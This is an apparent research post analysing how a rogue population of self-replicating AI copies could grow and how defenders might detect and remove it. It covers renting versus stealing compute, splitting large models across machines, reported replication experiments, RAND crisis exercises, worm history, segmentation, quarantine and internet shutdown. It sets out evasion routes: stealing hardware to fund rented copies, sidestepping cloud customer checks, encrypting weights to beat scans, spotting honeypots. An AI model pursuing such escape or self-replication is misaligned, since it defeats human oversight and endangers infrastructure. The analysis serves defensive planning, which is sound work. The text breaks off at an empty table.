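The post supports only the milder part of his claim. It gives reasons to expect a slow botnet that would be hard to switch off because it has no center, but taking over the internet would need something much stronger. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes the researchers on one candidate, a "powerful cyber model that breaches datacenters at a high pace". Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centers, so whether a stronger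 model could do this remains untested.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in seeming to build powerful technology, and it filed to go public soon after the post. Canal thinks a more likely motive is that AI companies worry about one another's recklessness. The post's measurements undercut its most alarming reading, and a company that only wanted to exaggerate had little reason to publish the figure of 40 H100s.

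Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks it is reasonable to consider the scenario after the incidents of the preceding months, but warns against treating it as a prediction. She says of its likelihood that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". The experiments don't justify a much stronger claim, because they measure what a model can do when someone instructs it to replicate. They provide very little evidence of how often a model would try to replicate without instructions, or how often a criminal would instruct one to.

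### What is left for customer checks

Guan and colleagues call AI companies' safety controls, such as refusing requests or limiting use, "structurally irrelevant" to their worm because it uses no commercial AI service. Customer checks at cloud companies don't stop it either, because it never opens an account. It also pays no rent, so a copy can keep running without earning money.

Cloud companies could still act if the hijacked processor is one they rent to an honest customer, because usage monitoring might reveal the change and they can switch the processor off. They can do nothing about a processor they don't run, such as one in a university basement.

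*Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that copy themselves without copying the model's weights, and instead rely on a model that someone else runs. These agents are easier to cut off than agents that carry their own weights, because the company running the model can close the account. If an agent uses stolen credentials, the company first has to notice that someone other than its customer is using the account.

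Suppose a population of AI copies on hijacked devices doubles every five days, which fits Zhou and Freeman's estimate of a doubling time of days. It would grow from 10 copies to 100,000 in 66 days. If renting compute as well added the 2.31% a day used earlier to its growth rate, it would take 57 days. Customer checks that stopped all such rentals would therefore delay it by about nine days. To make the population shrink, defenders would have to shut down more than 13.9% of copies a day, which means the average copy could last about a week at most.

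This calculation undervalues customer checks because it counts all copies as equal. One rented copy that writes 100 tokens a second produces as much text as 256 copies on TV boxes, and household devices can't run the strongest models at a useful speed. If customer checks kept an AI out of the cloud, it would have to hijack two million devices to match what it could otherwise rent for $960 a day. The checks are therefore worth having, as long as the AI can't break into a data center instead.

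Owners of powerful processors can probably do more than sellers of cloud accounts to stop an AI that steals compute. In the Toronto design, the weaker machines had no model of their own and could no longer reason if they lost contact with every machine that had one. Guan and colleagues stress that removing any single machine would not halt the worm. But computers that can run a good model at a useful speed are much rarer than TV boxes and cameras, and a much larger share of them belong to organisations that could be made to secure them.

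## Is scarcity of compute a lasting limit on a rogue population?

Scarcity of compute can slow a rogue population's growth and probably keep it small compared with the legitimate AI industry, but it is a much less reliable limit on how dangerous the population becomes. Processors that run a good model at a useful speed are expensive, and a few companies own most of them. But better software keeps increasing what each processor can do, and high prices don't limit an AI that steals processors.

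### What a rented copy has to earn

A copy that rents its hardware can keep running only if

income per hour > number of processors × rent per processor-hour

In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the rent for compute could rise steeply. He reasons that if an H100 could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year at engineers' current pay, or about $28.50 an hour. He puts this at 15 times the spot price, which is what customers pay without a long-term contract. That implies a spot price of about $1.90 an hour.

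In the earlier example of an AI that pays its own rent, a processor rented for $1 an hour. A copy earning $1.50 an hour could save money at that price, but at $1.90 it loses 40 cents an hour. A copy earning $3 an hour can still expand at the higher rent, but it needs 290 hours instead of 84 to save a week's rent for a second processor, because the rent is higher and it saves less each hour. Rising rents therefore slow a population's growth before they stop it from renting at all.

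Companies would bid up the rent on processors that earn them more. Suppose each processor earns a company $28.50 an hour, and bidding has pushed the rent to $25. A rogue copy that does 80% as much useful work earns $22.80 an hour and loses $2.20 after paying rent. It could easily fall 20% short, since it might be an older model, pay people to act on its behalf, and turn down work that requires a legal identity.

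Expensive compute also makes weaker models harder to sell. If the best model finishes a job in 10 processor-hours and a weaker one takes 15, using the weaker model costs $9.50 more at $1.90 per processor-hour and $100 more at $20. Patel expects customers to pay a large premium for the most efficient model when compute is expensive. That would leave little paying work for a rogue AI without access to that model.

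A sceptic argued in a 2026 online debate that someone with sole access to GPT-3 in 2011 could probably have become a millionaire, but that anyone who built a business on it today would lose to competitors with better models. A rogue AI would have the same problem, because the companies competing with it for customers and processors can use the best models too.

Compute has already become more expensive. Patel reports that spot prices have risen more than 40% since February, and that Google is reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 processors, roughly twice the spot rate. Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year, while AI companies' compute has only tripled. *Is a compute crunch coming*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, also predicts a shortage soon, especially for the long tasks that AI agents do.

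The price argument does not hold when a new capability first appears. If an AI as good as a human engineer escaped before its developer released it, rents would not yet reflect what such an AI can earn. Running on one processor, it could earn $28.50 an hour and pay $1.90 in rent. In 12 hours, it would save enough to rent a second processor for a week. Rents would rise to match its earnings only once many companies had similar models.

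A rogue AI also wouldn't have to pay the prices that AI companies pay. Patel explains that the companies can't rely on the spot market because they need to secure their weights and customers' data, and they need enough processors in one place. A rogue AI running small models could use cheaper, less secure machines, as long as it could move when one shut down.

The $250,000 figure may also be too high. A reader told Patel that it could fall to $50,000, or about $5.70 an hour, once AI engineers are common. Patel doubts that extra AI labour would lower its own value so much, since economists generally find that skilled immigration does not reduce wages in the long run. But he admits that people have often been wrong about scarcity, and he expects compute to become cheap again once robots can build computers from sand and copper. So even on his view, high prices might last for years but would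 eventually end.

### Why theft escapes the price limit

A copy on a stolen processor pays no rent, so its earnings can support copies that lose money on rented processors. In the example above, a copy earning $1.50 an hour loses 40 cents an hour on a rented processor. A copy on a stolen processor keeps the full $1.50, which covers the losses of three copies on rented processors and leaves 30 cents. A population that steals a quarter of its hardware could therefore keep renting the rest at a price that would otherwise bankrupt it.

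High prices do strengthen the sceptics' argument that owners will notice a theft. Hijacking 125 H100s, enough to hold a 10-trillion-parameter model, costs the owner $5,700 a day in lost rent at today's spot price and about $85,600 at Patel's. Few companies would overlook the larger loss for long. High prices protect data centers much better than gaming PCs or university machines that sit idle at night, because the owners of those machines lose no rent.

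### Splitting a large model across machines

A model with 10 trillion parameters is too large for any single machine. A rogue AI without a well-equipped data center would have to split the model across several machines and send data between them for every token. One participant in the 2024 debate about autonomous replication calculated how much this would slow the model down.

The estimate assumes 20 rented machines with eight H100s each. Together they have 12.8 TB of memory, enough for 10 TB of weights and some working memory. Each machine holds a twentieth of the model, does its part of the calculation for a token, and passes an intermediate result, a list of about 32,000 numbers (32 kB), to the next machine. A 1 GB/s connection can carry about 30,000 of these lists a second, which the participant halved to 15,000 to be realistic.

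The model in the estimate uses only a quarter of its parameters for any one token, a common way to save computation. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 5 trillion operations, or 250 billion per machine. At 15,000 tokens a second, each machine performs 3.75 quadrillion operations a second, roughly 20–25% of its processors' capacity. The participant concluded that such a connection would probably, but not obviously, be good enough.

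Three-quarters of the processing power goes to waste, but the output still equals that of 150 agents writing 100 tokens a second. The 160 processors would cost $304 an hour at the spot price, so each agent would have to earn only about $2 an hour to cover this.

The arrangement soon stops being worthwhile on a slower connection. At one gigabit a second, an eighth of the speed, the same machines could support only 19 such agents, and each would have to earn $16 an hour. At 20 megabits a second, the home upload speed used earlier, all 160 processors together would generate about 38 tokens a second.

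The distance between machines adds a separate delay. If each transfer takes 50 milliseconds, as it might between continents, a token takes a second to pass through all 20 machines, and the agent can't begin its next token until then. Serving many agents at once keeps the machines busy but doesn't make any one agent faster.

A 30-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter has none of these problems, because it fits on one H100. The only important connection is the one between the processor and its own memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the speed of that connection as 3.35 TB a second for the H100, enough to read 30 GB of weights about 112 times a second. One agent could therefore write at most about 112 tokens a second.

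Scarce memory and slow connections mainly restrict large models, and newer processors are easing that restriction. The table uses the memory sizes that SemiAnalysis lists and includes only the memory needed to store the weights.

| Processor | Memory | Needed for a 30 GB model | Needed for a 10 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 1 | 125 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 1 | 71 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 1 | 56 |

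Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would cut the last figure to 28 processors. Connections between chips are also improving. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that includes memory and links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

For now, large models are hard to run without a data center. A sceptic pointed out in 2026 that people who manage to host Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, on their own equipment become moderately famous for a few weeks. A rogue AI would have to do this repeatedly without attracting attention.

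### How much of the world's compute would it need?

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI processors with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million of these H100-equivalents were in operation, since new chips take months to install. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the count compares each chip's peak speed with an H100's, and that most of its estimates for individual chips have a twofold range of uncertainty. The count covers only dedicated AI chips from the largest designers, so gaming PCs would add to the total.

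The total roughly tripled in 2025, so chipmakers added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. Epoch AI finds that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If chipmakers added 2.5 times as much capacity in 2026 as in 2025, the total would be about 53 million by the end of 2026.

The danger threshold in the growth model was 100,000 copies. If each copy ran a 30-billion-parameter model on one H100, the copies would use about 0.2% of those 53 million. If each copy separately loaded a 10-trillion-parameter model, they would need 12.5 million H100s, almost a quarter of the total. No population could take that many unnoticed, so scarcity looks like a firm limit for the larger model.

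But many copies could share one loaded set of weights. In the 2024 estimate, 160 H100s produced as much text as 150 fast agents. At that rate, about 107,000 H100s, again about 0.2% of the world's compute, could do the work of 100,000 agents. The main difficulty would be obtaining and hiding some 670 well-connected clusters of 160 processors each.

A sceptic quoted earlier forecast that rogue agents would never hold more than 1% of the world's inference compute. If half of the 53 million H100-equivalents were used for inference, 1% of that half would be 265,000. So the forecast could be correct even if the rogue population grew to more than twice the assumed danger threshold.

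Concentrated ownership helps keep rogue AIs away from most of this hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. But even if those five companies shut rogue AIs out completely, the other 29% of the 20 million H100-equivalents would be almost 6 million, about 58 times what 100,000 small copies need.

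Control over the use of compute may become more concentrated too. Epoch AI describes a simple scenario in which Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Within five years, they would be using about 80% of it. This would leave less for an AI that had to find compute elsewhere, but it wouldn't hinder one that started inside either company.

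### Does being outnumbered prevent a takeover?

If a rogue population used 0.2% of the world's compute, everyone else would have about 500 times as much. Most of that would be used for work unrelated to defence, such as writing software, generating video or choosing advertisements. If one processor in a thousand were used to search for rogue AIs, the defenders would have about 53,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the population's 100,000.

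Defenders don't need as much compute as a rogue population, because one engineer can switch off a cluster that runs thousands of copies. Companies could also move some of their compute to defence in an emergency, if someone recognised the emergency and the models they used were trustworthy. The majority of compute, which is in legitimate hands, is therefore best seen as a reserve whose value depends on how quickly people can put it to use.

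Relative size also matters more for some dangers than for others. An AI trying to earn money has to compete with every legitimate AI in its market, so it does badly if it is outnumbered and less capable. An AI trying to design a pathogen or disable a power grid needs enough skill and time, and millions of AIs doing unrelated work don't make its task harder. A takeover lies in between, because the AI would have to overcome organised resistance, which would be much stronger if people had AI on their side.

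For scarcity to be a lasting limit, a rogue population would also have to stay outnumbered. If the world's compute triples every year, it doubles about every 230 days. A population that doubles every 30 days takes a rapidly growing share of that compute until it runs short of hardware it can reach. Its share begins to shrink only when it grows less than threefold a year.

Growth in the world's compute may also slow. Patel divides the yearly tripling into a factor of 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories and 1.8 from AI taking over manufacturing capacity that used to serve other devices. He expects the last factor to begin running out by the end of 2027, when AI will already use 86% of one leading production process. Without it, compute would grow only about 1.7-fold a year and take 16 months to double. Slower growth would keep compute scarce and expensive for a rogue AI that rents,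 but a rogue population could also hold its share of the world's compute more easily.

### Getting more from the same processors

Scarcity of compute may not be a lasting limit, mainly because software keeps improving. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that capability per unit of compute grows about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no gain) to 50. At the central estimate, the compute needed for a given level of capability halves about every 141 days, somewhat faster than the 180-day halving assumed earlier for the danger threshold.

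Running costs have fallen too. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. This is partly because chips have improved, so the figures don't measure software progress alone. Neither estimate directly shows how much memory a copy needs, but both suggest that a fixed stock of hardware could support a much more capable population after a few years.

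Small models show the same trend. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics processor lag the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Some of those measures are tests of exam-style questions, which may overstate small models' abilities. Small models' failures in Anthropic's network test suggest that they lag further behind in the skills a rogue AI needs.

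Better software helps an AI that steals compute more than one that rents it. Suppose an improvement lets every processor do twice as much useful work. A rogue population on stolen machines can then run twice as many copies. A population that rents gets the same gain, but so do the companies it bids against, and they will pay more for a processor that does more. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that gains in efficiency increase total spending on compute. If rents doubled too, the renting population could run no more copies than before.

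The history of computing suggests, however, that compute is unlikely to stay expensive. Epoch AI cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the cost of computation, adjusted for inflation, fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. During such a decline, the newest processors can stay expensive to rent while the cost of any fixed amount of computation keeps falling, which would help a rogue AI that needs only a fixed amount.

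### The lag of open-weight models

The easiest way for a rogue population to get better software is to download open-weight models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that these have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, slightly more than Epoch AI measured in October 2025. The gap is wider in hacking ability, which matters more to an AI that steals compute. Epoch AI puts it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its index of cyber skills.

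The best open-weight models are large. A rogue AI may have to choose between a model that is a few months old and needs several data-center processors, and a model about a year behind that runs on a gaming PC. A population that can't get into data centers can only use the gaming-PC model.

A four-month lag gains very little time if the danger depends on the AI's absolute capabilities. In the growth model with a threshold that halves every 180 days, using models four months behind makes the threshold about 59% higher at any given moment. A population that doubles every 30 days would reach it only 17 days later. If the danger instead depends on whether defenders have better models, the lag is much more useful, because the rogue AI stays at a disadvantage for as long as the lag persists and defenders use their best models.

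Scarcity of compute could also make the lag longer. Patel argues that if compute becomes 15 times more expensive, developers without much revenue will struggle to keep up with the leading companies. Those developers may include some that release open-weight models. The lag has grown only slightly so far, which is weak evidence for this. Governments and companies could deliberately lengthen it by keeping the strongest models closed, though a rogue AI could still try to steal one.

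### Absolute size, relative size or speed?

Scarcity raises rents, which slows the growth of a rogue population that depends on renting compute. If rents exceed what its copies can earn, the population has to shrink or start stealing. Companies that rent compute create most of this limit unintentionally by bidding for the same hardware. The limit will probably be strongest over the next few years, while demand grows faster than chip production.

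A rogue population's small share of the world's compute is the more durable limit. The companies that own most of the world's processors can add new ones far faster than a fugitive AI is likely to. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all AI chips. Sceptics are probably right that a rogue population kept out of the main data centers could be held below 1% of the world's compute indefinitely, at least if its AIs are not far more capable than people.

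A rogue population could grow substantially even if its share of the world's compute stayed small. A constant 0.01% share would have been equivalent to about 2,000 H100s at the end of 2025 and would be equivalent to about 5,300 a year later. Software progress would also let the population do more with the same hardware. If it made each processor six times as productive every year, a population confined to 1,000 H100s could do as much after three years as 216,000 H100s could do at the start.

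That calculation depends almost entirely on the rate of software progress, which is very uncertain. At the top of Epoch AI's range, the 1,000 processors would do the work of 125 million after three years. At the bottom, they would be no more useful than before, and a cap on hardware would keep working.

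## Can detection and eradication improve in the time gained?

Defenders could probably get much better at finding and isolating rogue AI copies within a year or two if they started now. Preventing stored copies from starting again looks harder. Most publicly known preparation so far consists of exercises and recommendations.

Defenders have to notice that a population exists, find out what it is and who released it, remove the running copies, and stop stored ones from restarting. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the next. A company can wipe an infected server in an hour without learning what infected it, and then bring the AI back by restoring a backup.

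### Noticing the population

Detection currently relies on tests before a model's release and on monitoring by its developer, with limited checking by outsiders, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025). These methods may catch a model that is trying to escape, but once a copy runs on someone else's hardware, its developer can no longer monitor it. An open-weight model may never have had anyone monitoring it.

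The hardware's owners would then have to notice, and many would struggle to, because a company that has lost track of its own agents is unlikely to spot an extra one. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five claimed to have a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

Each owner would also see only part of the population. A cloud provider might see an odd account, a university might see a processor that is busy every night, and a bank might see a new customer who only ever pays for computing. None of these would alarm anyone on its own. Somani and colleagues found no agreement on the best warning signs of lost control, so even willing organisations wouldn't know what to report. Their report recommends a shared definition and criteria for detection, and better information sharing, including about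 who is using compute. It also asks governments to consider mandatory incident reporting.

Sharing warnings is not technically difficult, and industries such as banking already do it for ordinary cyberattacks. The large cloud providers could probably start a voluntary exchange without a new law. A legal duty to report would reach more companies but take longer. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* asked 24 US experts in early 2025 about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures, and found that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. The experts became more sceptical over three rounds of questions. But they answered well over a year before July's break-in at Hugging Face, and might be more hopeful now.

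Defenders can also set up honeypots, which are decoy computers that no honest user has any reason to touch, so every visitor is suspect. A honeypot for AI agents could offer what a rogue copy needs, such as a powerful processor with a weak password or a fake login for an AI service. A capable AI might learn to recognise decoys, but it would then have to inspect every target more carefully, which would slow its growth.

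Early detection helps a lot against a fast-growing population of AI copies. If the number of copies doubles every five days, defenders who take an extra month to notice will face 64 times as many.

### Finding out who is responsible

RAND has also studied how US officials might react to a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. About a third of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

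The exercise has two rounds. In the first, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. In the second, set a week later, the officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. The agents are spreading worldwide and have started taking over factories, but they don't communicate and nobody knows their goals.

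Participants badly wanted to know who was responsible, because the best response to one culprit ruled out the best response to another. If China had launched the attack, they would treat it as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they would want a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI were responsible, they would need China's rapid help to lock down networks, which the United States could hardly ask for while mobilising against China.

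Misidentifying the attacker could therefore be worse than taking longer to identify it. An AI that made its attacks appear to come from China might operate freely for months while the two countries confronted each other.

Participants did identify some measures that make sense whoever is responsible. Defenders could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centers that might be compromised, and prepare to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. They can therefore begin some of the removal work before they know who or what is responsible. They would still want to identify the model eventually, because they would then know how capable it is, which files to search for, and which company might know its weaknesses.

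The exercise doesn't show how long attribution would take, because the organisers gave participants the answer in the second round. It also starts late, with an attack that kills 26 people and is impossible to miss. By the second round, the AI has spread so far that many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. The problem would be much easier if defenders found the AI when it had only a few hundred copies.

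### What the officials lacked

Participants wanted to shut down only the systems most at risk, but they didn't know which those were. They had no list of infrastructure to unplug first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors instead. They also doubted that the government could carry out a selective shutdown, since private companies own most of these systems and foreign companies made many of the robots. Some suggested physical off switches, because a software switch might not work on a machine that the AI controls.

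They also lacked a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly. Much of the expertise is in AI companies, and the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information about what the AI was doing. The government could hire its own team or arrange in advance to borrow people from the companies. Borrowing them seems much faster, but it would be awkward if the AI had come from one of those companies.

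Smith and colleagues also report more ordinary gaps. Participants wanted communications that the AI couldn't compromise, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI. They also wanted a plan for talking to the public, but disagreed about what it should ask people to do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

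The participants expressed these wishes just after spending two hours in an imagined crisis, so the wishes are weak evidence about which capabilities would work. They are better evidence that the participants, some of whom had held senior posts, knew of no adequate plan for this kind of attack.

### Why one worm disappeared and others stayed

Computer worms give some idea of how completely a spreading program can be removed. The Morris worm infected several thousand computers within a day in November 1988, about a tenth of those on the internet. Administrators eradicated it completely, but later worms such as Code Red and Slammer persisted, according to *Santa Fe city government computers knocked out by worm*, a discussion on a mailing list for network operators.

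The number and kind of machines probably explain much of the difference. A few thousand computers at universities, laboratories and military sites had administrators who could clean them and had good reason to. By 2001 there were far more vulnerable machines, and many belonged to people who didn't know they were infected. The operator who made the comparison adds that internet providers generally treat worms as a network capacity problem, because they can't fix their customers' computers. That is one practitioner's view, but it describes a likely way for eradication to fail, in which nobody has enough reason to remove the remaining infections once they are tolerable.

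Code Red also shows how slowly people make repairs. Moore and colleagues note that it took 16 days to fix most of the vulnerable computers, and thousands still had the flaw six weeks after the outbreak. A rogue population that doubled every five days would grow about ninefold in 16 days, while one that doubled every 30 days would grow by only 45%. The same repair effort could therefore be useful against the slower-growing population but hopeless against the faster one.

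Because repair was too slow for a spreading worm, Moore and colleagues looked to containment, which meant blocking infected machines' traffic. They concluded that containment would have to be automatic because it had to start within minutes and leave almost no gaps.

They also warned against planning for an average outbreak. When they simulated a worm like Code Red spreading without any defences, it reached an average of 55% of vulnerable machines after four hours. In the worst 5% of runs, it reached more than 80% because it happened to find good targets early. A rogue AI could also happen to find a poorly guarded cluster in its first week, so a defence that only just copes with the typical case would fail fairly often.

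### Where an adaptive AI differs from a worm

A worm such as Code Red sent much the same attack to every machine, so defenders could block every copy with a single content filter, however many machines were infected. Moore and colleagues point out that this fails if the worm changes its form. The Toronto worm described earlier tailored its attack to each target, so a filter for one attack would often miss the next.

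Every copy of a rogue AI needs the model's weights, which are harder to vary than its methods of attack. Companies could scan their networks for known weight files, much as antivirus software looks for known malicious programs. But the AI could encrypt or compress the files, and with an open-weight model, many matches would belong to honest users.

Blocking an infected machine's internet address works no matter what the attack looks like. But defenders must add the address of each newly infected machine to the blocklist, and a mistake cuts off a healthy machine.

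AI copies spread slowly compared with earlier worms, which helps defenders. Slammer infected over 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. In Palisade's test, each new AI copy took about 50 minutes, and Anthropic's estimates for cheap household devices run to days. A response that takes a few hours would have been useless against Slammer but might be fast enough against AI copies. Faster hardware and better models will shorten this interval, so defenders should not plan on always having this much time.

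If defenders shut down an adaptive AI's copies one provider at a time, the surviving copies can learn which behavior gave the others away. Defenders would often do better to watch quietly, map as much of the population as possible, and then remove many copies at once. The risk is that the population keeps growing while they watch.

### Segmentation, patching and quarantine

Segmentation divides a network so that a compromised machine can reach only a few others. It doesn't require defenders to recognise an attack. Jackson borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that tightly connected systems leave little time to notice an error and respond. Segmentation loosens those connections, so an infection in one hospital department need not spread to the whole hospital.

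Limiting spread between groups of computers can even make a growing infection shrink. Suppose each infected office computer or server infects, on average, 0.6 machines of its own kind and 0.5 of the other kind before someone cleans it. The infection would die out within either group alone, but it grows across the two because each infected machine infects 1.1 others in total. If a barrier cuts the infections between the groups to 0.1 per machine, the total falls to 0.7 and the infection dies out.

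*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) calculates a similar example for harmful instructions that spread between two classes of AI agent. Isolating the agents and controlling what they can store lowers the average number of new cases each case causes from 1.092 to 0.381. Matsuoka chose the inputs for illustration, so the size of the drop is not a measurement. The general point is still sound, and companies can already buy and install the equipment to segment their networks.

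Even complete physical separation, called an air gap, can fail. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an online post, criticises a RAND paper for listing air gaps among the safeguards that might hold against a superintelligence, because the Stuxnet malware had already crossed one. The post also argues that upgrading the world's defences could take years, and that decision-makers who are unconvinced of the danger are unlikely to try. These are good reasons not to rely on segmentation against a superintelligence, but each extra barrier still gives the error-prone models in the 2026 experiments another step at which they can fail.

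Patching will also continue to work, because an AI can't use a flaw that no longer exists. AI tools that find flaws and write repairs could speed up work that takes programmers days. They help less when owners don't install updates, which was part of the trouble with Code Red. Small utilities and health-care providers often struggle to follow even today's security advice, so governments would probably have to pay for their tools and send people to help.

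Internet providers could disconnect infected machines whose owners do nothing. Schneier, in *Internet Quarantines*, discusses a proposal by Scott Charney of Microsoft that providers cut infected computers off, clean and update them, and then reconnect them. Many private networks already keep out computers that lack current patches or approved antivirus software. Extending this to households could greatly increase the removal rate on TV boxes and similar devices, which nobody currently looks after. Providers would need legal authority and a quick way to correct mistakes, particularly for customers who make emergency calls over the same connection.

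### Shutting down the internet or destroying electronics

If a rogue AI had already spread around the world, governments might consider much more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a few that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice against an AI that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. Vermeer, who also worked on the Robot Insurgency study, concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution.

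The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse wrecks electronics on the ground, but nobody could be sure of the effect without trying it. At full strength, the pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, possibly enough to destroy small components. But a building with metal walls and no windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centers may be well shielded because of how they are built.

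The strongest part of each pulse would also cover only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. The pulses could cripple the power grids and communications that people would need to recover, and the AI might return from backups. Vermeer thinks it would usually be better to cut the power to specific data centers.

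Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but a complete shutdown would be very hard. One method targets the system that tells networks how to reach one another. If all the largest network companies withdrew their routes from it at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the US government would have to control nearly all of these companies at the same time, and most are probably based abroad.

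Another method is to shut down the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run the 13 root servers at the top of this directory, so shutting the servers down is more practical. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day. But an AI could keep using the internet by storing its own list of addresses, which most people could not do.

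Physically cutting connections would be more reliable if anyone could cut enough of them. Vermeer counts more than 1,000 exchanges, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would still carry some.

A partial shutdown would hinder an AI's growth more than its coordination. At 20 megabits a second, a 30 GB model takes over three hours to send, but a short instruction takes a fraction of a second. Copies that already had their weights could keep running. The shutdown would also hinder the people trying to find them, who use the internet to share warnings and distribute patches. Vermeer stresses that a shutdown could at best contain the AI. People would still have to eradicate it by other means, and do so without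 the internet.

His pessimism applies only to the late stage he studied. He deliberately left out local measures, such as separating networks or cutting power to a data center, though he thinks they are likely to be critical parts of a wider strategy. He also excluded any plan that would require lengthy negotiation with other countries during the crisis. If governments agreed on a plan beforehand, they could act together on each country's own networks, which he thinks could make better options available.

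### Using AI to hunt AI

Vermeer also considers two kinds of defensive AI, which he thinks are more likely to work than the other options but still highly speculative. The first, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto computers and use their processing power for pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. It would also leave less for the computers' owners and might be difficult to remove afterwards.

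The second, "hunter/killer AI", would break into infected machines and delete the rogue copies. It would need hacking skills at least as good as its target's, and it would have to stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict, because restrictions that keep the hunter under control could also make it lose. However, the hunter could use whole data centers openly, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for processors.

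Network operators have seen one self-spreading program displace another. According to the mailing-list discussion, the Nachi worm sometimes took over from an older worm called Blaster, which left the network infected with Nachi instead. Digital vermin pose roughly the same danger.

Defenders could get much of the benefit without releasing anything that spreads. A cloud provider could let an AI search its own logs for suspicious accounts, and a company could let one inspect its own servers and delete what it finds. Such a tool has permission to run, so it doesn't need to break in or copy itself. It can't reach a hijacked machine whose owner won't run it, but it could protect the data centers where a rogue population would gain the most.

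### Preventing stored copies from restarting

Cleaning an infected system is harder than stopping the AI running on it. Matsuoka studies organisations whose AI agents carry a dormant harmful instruction, and finds that partial cleaning leaves the danger in place. Replacing the model doesn't remove an instruction stored in the agent's memory or in an add-on. If the compromised agents can alter the backups, restoring from them may reinfect the system. A proper recovery has to rebuild every place where the system stores information.

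A rogue copy with its own weights would leave traces similar to those of these agents, which were not escaped copies. Defenders would have to look for saved weights, the software that runs them, stolen passwords, and any scheduled task that could restart the copy. They would also have to fix the flaw that let the AI in, or another copy could enter the same way. An organisation can prepare by keeping backups under separate credentials that no AI agent can use, and by practising a full rebuild.

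If a closed model escaped, all the stolen copies would come from one theft, and defenders might be able to trace them. With an open-weight model, they can't realistically delete every stored copy, as explained earlier, so they would need a permanent service to find and remove rogue copies.

### Emergency plans

An emergency plan has to define when an emergency begins. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach among AI companies to reporting rising risks. Without a clear threshold, a cloud provider that found 50 suspicious copies of an AI might spend a week deciding whom to call. A usable plan would also include who can order a shutdown, how much evidence they need, and who compensates a customer cut off by mistake.

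Some governments have started to rehearse for AI crises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila developed for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members responding to cyberattacks by criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model. This is useful practice, but misuse of a known model is easier to handle than a population of rogue AIs, because the government can identify the model's operator and ask it to restrict access.

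The table gives rough guesses of how long the main measures would take to build, assuming steady funding and political support.

| Measure | Task it helps with | Time to build | Current state |
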